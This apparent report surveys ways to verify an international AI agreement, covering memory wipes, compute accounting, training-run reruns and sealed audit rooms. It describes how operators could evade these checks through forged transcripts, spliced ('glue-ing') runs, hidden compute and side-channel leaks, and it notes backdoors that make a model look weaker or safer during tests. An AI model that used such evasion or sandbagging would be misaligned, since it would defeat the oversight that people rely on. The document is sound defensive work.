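Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, wiping an attached drive and more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of working memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Each value in the fill data depends on earlier ones, so recalculating a missing value means redoing a long chain of operations. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor could do about 41,000 of these operations, and arranged the data so that recalculating any missing value would take at least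 65,536. Amodo later corrected its first published results, which had left out part of this condition.

On the corrected figures, Amodo Design estimates that one tray of servers in a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes to wipe, not counting the disks. With the disks, a system would take about 24 hours. Amodo got the 24-hour figure by filling a single 1 TB drive and scaling the result up to 15 TB, rather than by timing a wipe on a rack. The drive started at its advertised speed but soon slowed to a small fraction of it, and took about an hour and a half to fill.

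Amodo expects the test to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped in total with a stripped-down operating system. The widely repeated figure of more than 100 TB is an outside reader's interpretation of Amodo's table of memory types. It counts the reserve space on every drive in a rack, which the host computer cannot normally reach. Amodo puts a rack's total memory at around 500 TB, so leaving 100 TB unwiped would miss a fifth of it and make the proof almost worthless. Removing the disks from the racks, one of the designs Amodo wants to study, might settle the matter and would also eliminate most of the delay. If a wipe then took 43 minutes, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of the rack's time.

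### Accounting for compute and memory

Inspectors can also work out how much of a data centre's capacity the declared work uses and ask what the rest is used for. They need traffic records, an estimate of the machines' capacity, and reruns of a sample of requests to measure how many GPU-hours or how much memory each one needs. A site with 1,000 GPUs has 24,000 GPU-hours a day. If its declared requests need 23,000, at most about 4% of its GPU time remains for anything else.

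Errors in either estimate carry over into the remainder. GPU-hours can also be the wrong thing to count, because a chip that is busy by one measure may be idle by another. Lucid Computing notes that memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The inspectors therefore have to count whichever resource a second, undeclared job would need. Counting memory may work better than counting arithmetic, provided that the declared model and its customers' conversations fill nearly all of the memory.

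Demand also falls at night, leaving honest operators with spare capacity. To pass the check, they would have to switch off the idle chips in a way inspectors could confirm, or run agreed dummy work on them and pay for the electricity.

### Why reinforcement learning changes the requirements

All of these checks would be easier to design if training always looked like the runs in the first example. But much of reinforcement learning is inference. The chips producing practice attempts need little communication with one another, and their output is ordinary text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would hinder such training at all. Clymer is more pessimistic and thinks the prototypes he examined would hardly slow training, since inspected machines could do the inference while a small number of chips elsewhere updated the model.

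The problem is worse after a restart than during a halt, because a permitted training site could use practice attempts produced at many inference-only sites. Even an agreement that counted practice attempts towards the limit would miss these unless inspectors could tell which model produced them. Knowing how a country divides its computing between training and inference would not be enough. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expresses a similar doubt about relying on such broad totals.

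Clymer proposes three thresholds and thinks that, with today's algorithms, meeting any one of them would probably slow training substantially.

| Threshold | Reason for it | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work accounts for over 95% of computation | Undeclared sites might already supply about 5%, so a smaller remainder adds little | No robust version when Clymer wrote |
| Memory wipes every few minutes | A 100 KB per second limit would not let a new set of weights arrive between wipes | 43 minutes per wipe without disks (Amodo's estimate) |
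| Unexplained output below 0.01% | Too little can leave the rack to be useful for training elsewhere | About 1% in the prototypes Clymer considered |

The first threshold depends on a guess about how much computing is hidden. If undeclared sites held only 1% of a country's computing, the 5% left unaccounted for at declared sites would be five times as large, and inspectors would want to account for 99%. The second can't be met for now, because it requires a wipe every few minutes and each wipe takes 43 minutes. The third requires reruns to explain the original output a hundred times better than they do now.

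Clymer originally concluded that nobody had shown any of the three to be feasible at short notice. After more thought and conversations, he added a note saying that developing them quickly was feasible and that researchers would probably build prototypes of some within a few months. He thought recomputation and memory accounting were the most likely to work. He still has a doubt about the algorithms. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked under such constraints, if any exist. But he sees no fundamental reason why training must involve more communication than inference, and AI systems that could do research quickly might find a way around the constraints much sooner. Developers might also learn a great deal from many small experiments, each fitting inside one rack.

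### Bounding each task

Reuter and colleagues (2026) address the same doubt differently in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They look for a property that inference has and frontier training must lack, whatever the algorithm. The property they propose is that inference can be divided into small, separate tasks.

The operator first commits to a fixed program and a fixed set of weights. It must then show that everything entering and leaving the data centre divides into pairs of an input *x* and an output *y*. Every *x* must be smaller than a limit *a*, every *y* must be smaller than a limit *b*, and the committed program must get from *x* to *y* in no more than *c* operations. The inspectors check a sample of the pairs against these three limits, so they don't have to decide whether the program counts as training.

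A customer who submits a very long document might send a million tokens, or 2 MB at two bytes per token. A trillion-weight model needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to read it, at two operations per weight for each token. The training run described earlier used 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Treated as a single task, it has about 20 million times the customer's input and 60 million times the computation, so limits on each task's input and computation would rule it out even if they left customers generous room.

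Dividing the run into separate steps doesn't solve the operator's problem, because each step needs the current weights and the optimiser's working records, which the previous step has changed. The original commitment doesn't cover the changed values, so they would have to count as input. At 8 to 16 bytes per weight, the range in Lucid Computing's analysis, they total 8 to 16 TB for this model, at least four million times the customer's 2 MB.

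Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their protocols while carrying out a frontier training run, even if it used algorithms designed to defeat them. This is hard to reconcile with Clymer's suspicion that developers might one day compress what a model learns from an example to less than the size of the example. They disagree about how much information one stage of training must pass to the next. The gap is now so large that training methods would have to improve enormously to close it, which makes bounded tasks a more reliable basis for a check than a traffic limit alone.

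A model with fixed weights could still produce practice attempts within the three limits. The limits obstruct the next stage, when the weights change and the operator needs the new version on its inference machines. The operator would then have to register a new commitment, so the agreement must control how often operators may do this and require them to explain where the new weights came from.

### Prototypes, cost and lead time

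Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. It has separate projects on packet fingerprints, tap design, memory wipes and power analysis. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has also built a bandwidth limiter for individual trays of servers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses data from one of Amodo's H200s. Its power recordings cover 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and include 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings. That is a much more varied test than a single small model could provide, though power readings would only supplement the other checks.

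Amodo's own status report on the recomputation approach graded four of 17 engineering workstreams active, six not started and seven not on track, and it called the prospects for memory wipes uncertain. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* points out that the algorithms have advanced much faster than the work of turning them into an installable system. The security of the recomputing servers, the installation of taps, physical audits and the reporting of results are all off track. Nobody had begun organised attacks on recomputation, so its resistance to a capable opponent is largely unknown. Lucid is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

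The equipment looks cheap compared with the data centres it would monitor. Rodriguez and Cox, in the interview with Kokotajlo, say the hardware for Plan A would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that would be $10 million to $100 million. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company's engineers could install simple software limits in a couple of person-weeks, but rivals would need physical limits, which are more expensive.

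These figures may leave out much of the burden on AI companies. Under Lucid Computing's design, a model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its pod. It would have to send a request to outside machines, which would do the work and return the result as a new query. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers, although it expects ordinary text services to need only modest re-engineering. The random router may also slow the service when demand is high.

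Clymer expects the stricter measures to take around a year to put in place and to gain at least another year if governments introduce them early enough. That would give engineers two years to build more robust security features into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the existing technology for proving what a GPU is running does not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

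Traffic limits need simpler equipment than recomputation, so governments could install them sooner. Lucid Computing proposes them as a first phase, with recomputation to follow. A restart begun in that phase would have reasonable protection against the training of a large new model from scratch across inference racks, but very little against reinforcement learning. Until recomputation or reliable accounting was working, each side would have to assume that the other's inference sites could contribute practice attempts to the other's permitted training, and set the training limits low enough to allow for that.

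## Checking a declared training run

At the sites where the agreement allows training, inspectors know that the chips are training a model, but they have to find out whether it is the run both sides approved. Suppose that run is the trillion-weight example used earlier, with 20 trillion tokens of text and 100,000 GPUs running for five weeks. At ten seconds a step, it takes about 300,000 steps, each using 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP on some 66 million tokens. Repeating the whole run would take a second cluster of the same size, so inspectors have to judge the operator's record of it from samples.

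### From declaration to verdict

Before the first training step, the operator writes a declaration. It contains the training program and its settings, the starting weights, the data in the order the program will read them, the chips to be used, and the planned total FLOP. The operator gives the other side a commitment to each part but keeps the data.

During the run, the operator saves checkpoints and immediately sends the other side a commitment to each one. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser state as well as the weights, which together take up 8 to 16 TB for this model. Saving one every 100 steps produces about 3,000 checkpoints, which require 24,000 to 48,000 TB of storage in total.

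The inspectors wait until then to choose which segments to check, and they choose at random, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could train honestly in those segments and invent the rest. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. To check one, the inspectors load the earlier checkpoint in a secure facility that protects the operator's secrets, run the declared program on the declared data in the declared order, and compare the result with the later checkpoint.

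Checking 300 segments of 100 steps each would repeat a tenth of the run and keep 1,000 GPUs busy for nearly a year. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, designed for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model they are not allowed to see. The company commits to the state of the model at frequent intervals but saves full checkpoints less often. When a customer picks a segment, the company recomputes the missing state from the nearest earlier checkpoint, and the commitment shows whether it did so correctly. With a commitment after every step, inspectors in the example could use this method to check 300 single steps in three and a half days on 1,000 GPUs. But the recomputed state has to match the original bit for bit, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

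If the operator cannot produce data that match a commitment, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the declaration may be false, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the inspectors' own software may have a bug. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for an agreed procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until both sides can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. Without such a procedure, a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and a real malfunction could end the deal even though the operator was honest.

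### Shavit's design

Much of this procedure comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that the chips themselves collect the evidence. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights then in memory, and store a fingerprint of the copy. The moments would be random because an operator who could predict them could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

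Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to account for each fingerprint with a training transcript (the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints). Shavit argues that even one chip's share of a large model contains millions of numbers, so nobody is likely to find a second legitimate run that ends in exactly those values.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips when the forbidden run is large. Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require inspecting 771 chips a year. These figures assume that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. They apply only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.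 Shavit estimates that finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, all more powerful than the H100, would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

The firmware is the weak point. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat those features on chips that have them. He relies on physical inspections to reveal tampering. Newer designs for use between rival states keep Shavit's transcripts and random reruns, but mostly record activity from outside the chip, using the network taps described earlier.

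### Forged transcripts

Shavit adapted the transcripts from a method for settling disputes over who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) requires the owner to save checkpoints and the order of the data so that a verifier can rerun some segments of the training. The verifier accepts a segment if the recomputed weights *W′* differ from the recorded weights *W* by less than a small tolerance, ‖*W* − *W′*‖ < ε. The paper defines a spoof as a proof that passes this check but takes less computation than honest training.

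Zhang and colleagues soon forged transcripts for a model they had not trained, starting from its final weights and its data (*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains how such a forger can save effort. The forger trains honestly for far fewer steps than the transcript lists, then constructs artificial data for a single step that appears to lead from the resulting weights to the stolen ones.

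A cheating government would be in a better position than these forgers because it would have carried out the real run. It would know the true transcript and could alter only the parts it wanted to hide. Shavit points out that it might also spend more on the forgery than the original training cost, so expense alone might not deter it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. If inspectors also account for the operator's chips, as they would at inference sites, the operator will have little computing power left for forgery.

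*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) adds defences in a scheme called proof-of-training-data. The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random process that the operator cannot control, which prevents forgeries that depend on a carefully chosen data order. Inspectors also test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. This test only requires running the model, so they can apply it to every segment and rerun the training, which takes more computation, for only a few.

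These defences don't cover all training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that the memorisation test works only for training on a fixed set of examples, and that models may not always memorise recent data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own data as it trains, so the operator can't commit to that data at the start. The operator could still commit to the practice problems, the grading program and the random seed. The inspectors would then rerun some of the model's attempts at the problems to check that the declared checkpoint produced them.

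The training program may itself be a forgery. As Baker and colleagues explain, an operator could submit code that reads ready-made weights hidden in the "data" and copies them into the model. A rerun would reproduce the result perfectly. They suggest requiring every update to have the form

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ),

where the *g*'s are the gradients so far and *u* is a simple function, perhaps short enough to write in under 10,000 characters of the programming language Python. Common optimisers fit this form, and a long list of ready-made weights does not.

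Nobody has proved that any collection of such tests is complete, and Baker and colleagues describe the experimental evidence for the main ones as limited. But inspectors have an advantage because they run their tests after a forger has committed to a transcript. Shavit suggests that they keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the forger has to commit without knowing all the tests they will run. Inspectors could also store the committed records and test them again years later with better methods.

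### What a random sample catches

Let *f* be the fraction of segments that are false and *n* the number that inspectors check. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false and the inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding one. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the same sample size works equally well for small and large runs with the same fraction of false segments. The table applies the formula to the example, with single steps as segments.

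| False part of the run | Computation involved | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 26% | About 3,000 |
| One step | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.1% | About 287,000 |

This protects well against an operator who invents most of a run, but much less well against one who hides something small. Even a tenth of a percent of this run is more computation than the MIRI draft allows for all further training of a finished model, and 300 checks would miss a hidden portion of that size about three times in four. Under the payoffs set out at the beginning, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one half. To reach that, the inspectors would need about 700 single-step checks, which would take a feasible eight days on 1,000 GPUs.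 If winning the race were worth much more than those payoffs assume, they would need several thousand checks.

Rerunning a practical number of training steps will not reliably find a single false one. Suppose a company has trained a better model on hidden chips. It could begin the approved run honestly, replace all the weights with those of the hidden model at step 150,000, and then continue honestly. Every step except one would pass a rerun, and 300 checks would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Baker and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack, because the operator joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one.

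The best defence they describe is to run tests that need little compute on every segment. Replacing a whole model would make the weights jump much further than in normal training, and the model's error would probably jump too. The operator could keep each jump small by spreading the change over thousands of steps, but then thousands of steps would be false, and rerunning random segments would work again. Together, the tests and reruns therefore protect fairly well against this attack.

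A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain signal. Planting one need not cause any such jump, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, cite research showing that a few training examples can be enough. A rival government might not care about most backdoors in the other side's model, but it would care about one that made the model appear weaker or safer during tests. Jin and colleagues recommend checking the part of every step where data enter the model, and only a sample of the rest of the computation. Donaghy and colleagues would instead have many volunteers rerun different steps until they had covered the whole run. That is plausible for their public model, which has 1.6 billion weights, but for the example it would require another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

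### Why honest runs differ in their last digits

An honest rerun usually gives a result very close to the recorded one, rather than the exact match the inspectors have assumed so far. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum affects the answer. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the answer is zero, because the small number is lost in rounding. If the computer first subtracts 10⁸ from 10⁸ and then adds 10⁻⁶, the answer is 10⁻⁶.

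A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of circuits and may add the partial results in whatever order they finish. Different chip models also divide the work differently. These variations change how the sum is rounded. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before it, so the differences between runs grow. Srivastava and colleagues used the same data order, random seed and software version on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the software's deterministic settings switched on. Each type gave the same result every time, but the results differed between types. The accuracy of an image-recognition model ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

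They then made the results identical. The chips calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removed most of the differences. Occasionally two chips got values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logged which way it had rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copied its choice. Training then replicated exactly between every pair of GPU types for two models, ResNet-50 (23 million weights, trained from scratch to recognise images) and GPT-2 (117 million weights, further trained on Shakespeare).

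After compression, the logs took up 91 to 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2. For comparable precision, proof-of-learning would require saving GPT-2's weights at every step, which would have taken 2.78 GB each time. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Exact replication also helps settle disputes. Srivastava and colleagues arrange the fingerprints of successive checkpoints in a tree, so that the two sides can find their first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range. For 300,000 steps, that takes 19 comparisons. A third party then needs to rerun only one step to see who is right. But their auditor repeats the entire run before the search begins. In an agreement based on sampling, the same search would help within a disputed segment.

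The size of the logs would be a serious problem for a frontier run. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, which works out to about 35 KB of log per token. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would need 700,000 TB, and a larger model would need more per token. The auditor used at most about one log entry in 11 million, but nobody could tell beforehand which entries those would be. Speed would also be a problem, because AI chips are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the 16-bit arithmetic large runs mostly use.

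### The cost of exact replay in large runs

More recent methods avoid the logs by fixing the order of the additions, which is becoming normal on a single type of chip. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, write that the industry increasingly treats exactly repeatable training as standard practice, because engineers need it to trace faults in expensive runs.

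Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, slows down the most when training is made repeatable. In a widely used program, fixing the order of additions when computing attention's gradients reduces the speed of that calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rescheduled the work so that chips spent less time waiting to add, which made the repeatable version up to 1.28 times as fast. They measured only this operation, on Nvidia H800s, and did not time a complete frontier run. If the operation took a fifth of training time, the full 37.9% penalty would lengthen the run by about 12%, and the rescheduling would recover part of that.

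Getting identical results from different types of chip requires more changes. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, which builds tools for training across scattered computers, trained Open-1B so that anyone can rerun any step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. To do this, they had to fix the order of additions in every sum, forbid a common shortcut that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and treat extremely small numbers as zero on every machine because Apple chips do. Adding in a fixed order is slower than letting each chip use the order that suits it best.

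Inspectors would therefore prefer to rerun segments on the same type of chip the operator used. American inspectors checking a Chinese cluster of Huawei chips, for example, would need their own Huawei chips and would have to get reliable results from hardware they did not trust.

Exact replay of reinforcement learning must cover two programs, one that produces the practice attempts and another that updates the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the two often calculate noticeably different probabilities for the same text, and presents a method that makes them match bit for bit. Because the mismatch can harm learning, developers have their own reasons to make the programs agree. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a major cause of differing outputs in inference is that servers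 group customers' requests into batches, and the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the overhead of preventing this to about 34% and then extended their method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may still give different results for the same computation. *Vosti* (2026) describes tests of such settings in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. On one model with 8 billion weights, several settings gave identical results in every comparison. But one SGLang setting did so in only 3 of 384 comparisons between processing a text all at once and generating it token by token. Inspectors would have to test each combination of model, program and settings before a run began, or they would spend much of the following month investigating honest errors.

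### Tolerances and recorded details

A developer could reasonably object that exact replay means re-engineering its whole software stack. Frontier companies write custom code for their chips and change it often, and each change could make the replay inexact. Open-1B partly supports the objection, because Gensyn had to build its own library of mathematical operations and accept some loss of speed.

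Inspectors may not need exact replay. Jin and colleagues compare recomputed values with recorded ones and accept differences up to a threshold that depends on the number format. Their system runs on standard equipment, but it made further training of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, take 14% to 36% longer, mainly because the GPUs had to stop to compute fingerprints. For the smaller model, the records took up 131 to 201 GB for every 2,048 training examples, so a pretraining run would need a much sparser record.

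A tolerance makes some forgery possible again, though much less than in 2021 if the operator cannot choose the order of the data and the inspectors test every segment for memorisation. It also rules out recomputing missing checkpoints from commitments, unless the operator's own machines can repeat their work exactly. That recomputation was what made single-step checks practical.

Alternatively, the operator can let its chips add numbers in whatever order they normally would, if it records enough for someone else to reproduce that order. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of the model among chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. With these details, an emulator can follow the same order of operations, even on different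 hardware. The overview's author has shown this for inference on a model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator that he had not yet optimised for speed.

This works only if the operator can record what fixes the order. In the fast version of attention that Qiang and colleagues describe, the order depends on which circuits finish first, so the operator could not reproduce it from a short record of the settings. For training, the operator would still have to switch to a repeatable version of that calculation and accept the slowdown. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia GPU for linear layers, which do much of a language model's arithmetic, but so far only for inference.

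The objection is therefore fairly strong against exact replay on any hardware, but much weaker against exact replay on the operator's own type of chip. Large developers already want that kind of replay for debugging, and a slowdown of 10% or 20% is a modest burden if it allows them to train at all. A restart could begin with tolerances and extra tests while developers converted their remaining code for exact replay.

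### Tying the record to chips and hours

A developer can pass every rerun of a declared training run and still hide a second run. Suppose the developer declares that each training step takes ten seconds but has found a way to do the same calculation in eight. Over five weeks, the saved time would be enough for an undeclared run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same chips. The reruns would all succeed, because they check the results of the calculation and not how long it originally took.

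As at inference sites, inspectors can use their reruns to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator may inflate this figure by declaring nearly the same work twice, or by adding calculations to the submitted code that its chips never performed. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect unnecessary calculations to be harder to find. Even an estimate accurate to 5% would leave 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, six times the MIRI draft's normal limit for a whole run. The estimate is much less precise than the reruns, and better determinism will not improve it.

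The record must also show when the work took place. Otherwise, the operator could complete the approved run in advance on hidden chips, then present its checkpoints on schedule while the declared cluster did something else. A commitment received on Tuesday shows that a checkpoint existed by Tuesday. To show that it did not exist on Monday, the inspectors can send an unpredictable number that the training program must use in its next calculations, for example as a random seed. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint. If the inspectors sent a new number every hour, the operator would have to do each hour's training in roughly that hour. To establish which machines had done it, the inspectors would also need network taps or records from the chips.

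A verifier also needs to know where the starting weights came from. Shavit would require every run to begin from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed, so that an operator cannot present one long run as several short ones. An agreement that also allowed further training of existing models could accept an earlier checkpoint as a starting point if the record of its training was on file, and add the FLOP from both runs. This would fill a gap in the MIRI draft, which has no rule for successive runs.

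### Runs across several data centres

Developers may divide a large run among several sites when no single site has enough power or chips. Each site trains on its own share of the data and exchanges gradients with the others. An inspector at one site can see the incoming gradients but cannot tell whether they came from the declared data at another site or from a hidden cluster contributing extra training. Every site therefore has to keep its own record, and the sending site's commitments to outgoing data must match the receiving site's commitments to incoming data.

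If two sites exchanged the example model's 2 TB gradient at every step, they would send about 600,000 TB in each direction over the run, far too much to store comfortably. If replay were exact, the operator could keep only the commitments and regenerate a gradient when the inspectors asked for it. If replay were accurate only within a tolerance, a regenerated gradient would not match its commitment, so the operator would have to save the original gradients for every step the inspectors might choose.

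Methods like DiLoCo reduce the storage but complicate the reruns. If the sites combine results every 500 steps, there are only about 600 exchanges, or 1,200 TB in each direction. But between exchanges, each site has a slightly different version of the model, so the inspectors need separate checkpoints from every site, and rerunning one site's segment doesn't check the others.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that taps are harder to use for training than for inference. The monitored area may have to include the whole cluster, or else the taps must handle the very fast links inside it, probably by recording random samples of light in the optical fibres. The links between sites carry less traffic and are easier to tap, but inspectors have to find all of them.

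Some of the software for multi-site records already exists. Donaghy and colleagues define a sequence of training data that does not depend on how many machines share the work, so a run that continues after some machines fail still uses the same data in the same order. One device can later replay a step by processing each machine's share in turn. Their model is about 600 times smaller than the example. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training for future work.

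Several owners could also avoid notice by splitting a run among themselves. Shavit considers a government that makes many companies each contribute a small fraction of their chips, so that an audit of any one company would probably find nothing. He suggests treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, which takes many more inspections and may be feasible only for the largest runs. For an approved run, the parties could require the operator to name every site beforehand. If one of those sites refused inspection, perhaps because it was in a third country, the inspectors could not vouch for the finished model, because gradients computed at that site would have affected every weight.

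## Checking a run without exposing its secrets

Inspectors need the model's weights, its data and the training program to repeat part of a training run, and these are also what a rival would most like to steal. In the trillion-weight example, a government that handed over the last checkpoint would give its rival the product of 100,000 GPUs working for five weeks.

The inspectors also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that an operator who saw the tests in advance could train a model to pass them. Harack would have computers do most of the inspecting, because people remember what they see, while both sides can read a program beforehand and confirm that it will release only an agreed answer.

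The machine that runs this program might leak the prover's secrets if the verifier supplies it, or approve everything if the prover does. The proposed methods therefore differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

### The verifier's machines in a sealed room

Inspectors could install their own computers in a room at the prover's site and never remove them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a room in detail. Its only outside network connections are a few guarded links, and it may need only three racks of equipment. The operator sends the data for each check into the room, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

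The room holds at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. They use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each cluster repeats the calculation, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

The verifier's cluster could still hide data in the light pulses that carry its verdict, for example by varying their timing. To prevent this, the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it as new light at randomised times. The prover could alter the message during this step, so a glass splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's machine, which compares it with the original. Questions enter the room over a link that has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing should be able to travel back. Both sides can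 examine these optical parts, in some cases with only a microscope.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when they wanted to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design. One system, CIVET, analysed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware and gave the inspectors only a yes or no. But rerunning AI training takes far more complex electronics. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, three decades of nuclear research produced no electronics that both sides trusted except extremely simple chips, so the paper's design relies on machines that check one another.

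The verifier doesn't have to trust the fast chips in its own cluster either. A small, simple device can give a GPU the inputs, withhold the recorded output so the GPU can't copy it, and then compare the GPU's output with the recorded one. American inspectors could therefore use Huawei chips to rerun work from a Huawei cluster without having to trust those chips.

This design is a working draft. Most of the components are ordinary commercial products, but engineers have not yet worked out how to install the machines, power them and load new software without creating another way for data to leak.

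### How much the room may leak

Computers give off radio waves and sound, and they disturb their power supply. A hostile machine could use any of these to send a message. Shielding, filters and jamming can weaken the signals. According to the overview, keeping such channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

At 1 kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds to leak, or about 250 years. But three pages of plain text, about 9,000 characters, would leak in 72 seconds, and they might describe a training method that took a laboratory a year to find. Some useful facts are even smaller. The number of layers in a model, for example, usually fits in a single byte. A leakage limit that protects the weights very well therefore does almost nothing to protect the ideas, which is a problem unless the two sides have already agreed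 to publish them.

Even a few bits leaked from the audit room could matter, so it needs much stricter protection than the inference racks, where a cheater has to move large amounts of data to gain anything. The room's small size makes this practical, but every monitored site would need one, and each room is another place where a leak could occur.

A malicious cluster could also leak information through the verdicts by deliberately disagreeing with the other clusters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. That estimate may be too low, because the cluster can also encode information in its choice of which checks to spoil. A hundred faults among 10,000 checks could encode about 800 bits, enough for 100 characters of text. A leak of that size is tolerable for most purposes, but a limit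 of thousands of faults would allow too much.

Questions about the purpose of a run are riskier than questions about arithmetic. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and answers questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. Spelling out the three pages would take 36,000 such answers. But a rival that already suspected the answer could learn a lot from one well-chosen question, so the prover would need a say in what the inspectors may ask.

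### The prover's machines

If the prover owns the machine that reruns the work, the verifier needs to see only commitments, which removes most of the risk of leaks. The verifier can confirm that the recorded data went in and the recorded result came out, but can't read the program that ran.

This may be enough at an inference site, where the task-size limits that Reuter and colleagues propose would rule out frontier training whatever the program did. At a training site, however, a single honest step takes in the whole training state, which is 8 to 16 TB in the example and leaves ample room to hide a second model. Without reading the program, inspectors couldn't tell whether it had calculated new weights or copied them from its input, the trick that Baker and colleagues warn about.

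Withholding the expected answer would not help much if the machine returned only a fingerprint of its result. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for all 300,000 steps of the example take up less than 10 MB, so a dishonest machine could store the whole list and pass every check without doing any training. To prevent this, the verifier's own device would have to receive the full result and compute the fingerprint. The device would then handle the model's weights, so the prover would want it in a sealed room. For approved training runs, this approach therefore either establishes little or amounts to the previous method.

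### A jointly inspected data centre

In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* proposed a neutral data centre that the two sides would build, maintain and guard together. The prover trains at its own site, where monitored equipment produces commitments to everything the chips process. The prover later encrypts the data needed for a check and sends them to the neutral centre, and the commitments show whether the data are the originals. The centre runs secret tests supplied by the verifier, gives both sides the results, and deletes the data in a way both can confirm.

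The commitments could come from security features inside the chips or from devices on the network. The Oxford report suggests using both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems that depend on different hardware.

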